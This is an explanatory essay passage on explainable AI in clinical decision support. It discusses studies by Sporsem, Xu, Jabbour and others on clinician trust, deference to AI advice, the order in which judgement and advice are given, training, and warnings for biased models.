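Before the 23 professionals used CORONET, Wysocki and colleagues asked them what they wanted from such a tool. Twenty wanted to know which features had contributed to the recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. They cared much less about the mathematics. CORONET did not report its uncertainty, so the study could not test whether reporting it would have helped.

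What people say they want may differ from what they find useful. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Cerebral palsy is a movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain. Specially trained clinicians usually can't diagnose it confidently until the child is between one and two years old, but earlier treatment works better.

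The team, which included two specialists in explainable AI, first tried to work out which patterns the model had found. This was extremely difficult, and the results did not satisfy the clinicians. The developers then built an application and tested it with three hospital clinicians and nine infants. The clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on the infant's further treatment, and the developers used their feedback to improve the software before the next infant arrived.

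A simple graph of the prediction was enough to win the clinicians' trust. They did not need to know how the model worked, as long as they could examine the prediction and compare it with their own assessment. One clinician described that assessment as a "gut feeling" from watching the child, which might have been hard to compare with a list of the model's reasons.

This approach depends on a clinician who can make the assessment without AI. In Norway, few clinicians outside the largest hospitals have this skill. The hospitals without such clinicians would benefit most from the software, but their staff would have much less to compare its prediction with. The study is also too small to show whether the clinicians would catch errors. About nine in ten infants in this kind of screening do not have cerebral palsy, so a group of nine infants would contain about one who does.

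Sporsem and colleagues connect their findings to Evaluative AI, an idea from the computer scientist Tim Miller. The system presents evidence for and against several answers instead of recommending one and defending it. For a skin lesion, it might rule out unlikely conditions, list three plausible ones and show which features support or contradict each. A pneumonia system built this way might list asthma as evidence that a patient is safe, and the doctor could reject that item but keep the rest. Weighing the evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation, so this approach suits decisions for which the doctor has time.

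### Judging before seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues directly tested the effect of the order in which participants saw the AI's diagnosis and gave their own. Half of the participants gave their own diagnosis first, and the other half saw the AI's first. The researchers called a participant "deferential" if the AI was also right on every image that person diagnosed correctly.

Seeing the AI's advice first increased the share of deferential physicians most, by 19 percentage points, when the advice came with a written rationale. Among lay users, the average increase was about 8 points and not statistically clear. Xu and colleagues report that both groups were less accurate on images the AI got wrong when they saw its advice first. But their final accuracy across all images was about the same in either order, perhaps because the AI was right so often that deferring to it usually led to the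 correct answer.

The measure of deference is crude for the physicians. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing both images that the AI got wrong, and would then be counted as deferential. The 19-point increase is therefore only suggestive, although it agrees with the sleep study, in which explanations helped most when professionals scored the recording before they used the AI.

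Asking for the doctor's judgement first takes time, but it would give the hospital a record of disagreements. If doctors disagreed with the AI on 30% of asthmatics but only 5% of other patients, the people who maintain the model would have a good reason to investigate, even if each doctor had seen only a few cases. Zewe describes a similar design in which the user proposes a diagnosis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

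### Training

Suman Pal, a hospital physician who was not involved in Jabbour's study, told The Hospitalist that researchers should explore how to train clinicians to recognise the uses and limits of AI. Lack and colleagues want such training to warn people explicitly against asking language models to explain their outputs. Neither offers evidence that training would help clinicians catch a faulty model.

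The best evidence in Xu's study is indirect. Participants with more expertise in skin disease were less likely to be deferential, and medical students were more deferential than physicians. This suggests that medical knowledge protects people from bad advice, but that knowledge takes years to acquire, and a short course on AI may not have the same effect.

The people who most need an AI's help may also be the most easily misled by it. Before seeing the AI's advice, deferential lay users were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for other lay users. Deferential physicians were also less accurate at the start, and they scored lower on a test of critical thinking.

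In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, a general warning about possible shortcuts helped people only if they had one particular kind of explanation and the shortcut was visible. Training clinicians about a specific fault, such as a model that infers age from bone, would probably work better, but a hospital that already knows about the fault does not need its clinicians to discover it.

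### Saying plainly that a patient is outside the intended group

A hospital that knows where a model is unreliable could put a warning on the screen. For the biased pneumonia model, the warning might read, "This model is unreliable for patients aged 80 or over. Do not use its pneumonia score." The doctor would not have to interpret a heatmap. For CORONET, the hospital could warn doctors that the score ignores complications of cancer treatment, which would remind them to check for these.

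Jabbour's study compared heatmaps against no explanation, and Xu's compared four displays, so neither shows how well such a warning would work. Columbia DBMI reports that Xu wants medical AI to be able to tell users clearly when not to rely heavily on an answer. Doctors might stop reading warnings that appear often, and those who do read a warning may still be influenced by a high score shown with it.

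A hospital can keep a biased model from misleading clinicians by withholding its score for the affected patients. In Jabbour's study, clinicians who were shown heatmaps would still have been about nine percentage points more accurate without the biased predictions. But withholding works only for patient groups that someone has already identified. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that researchers should validate models carefully to find biased behaviour before hospitals use them.
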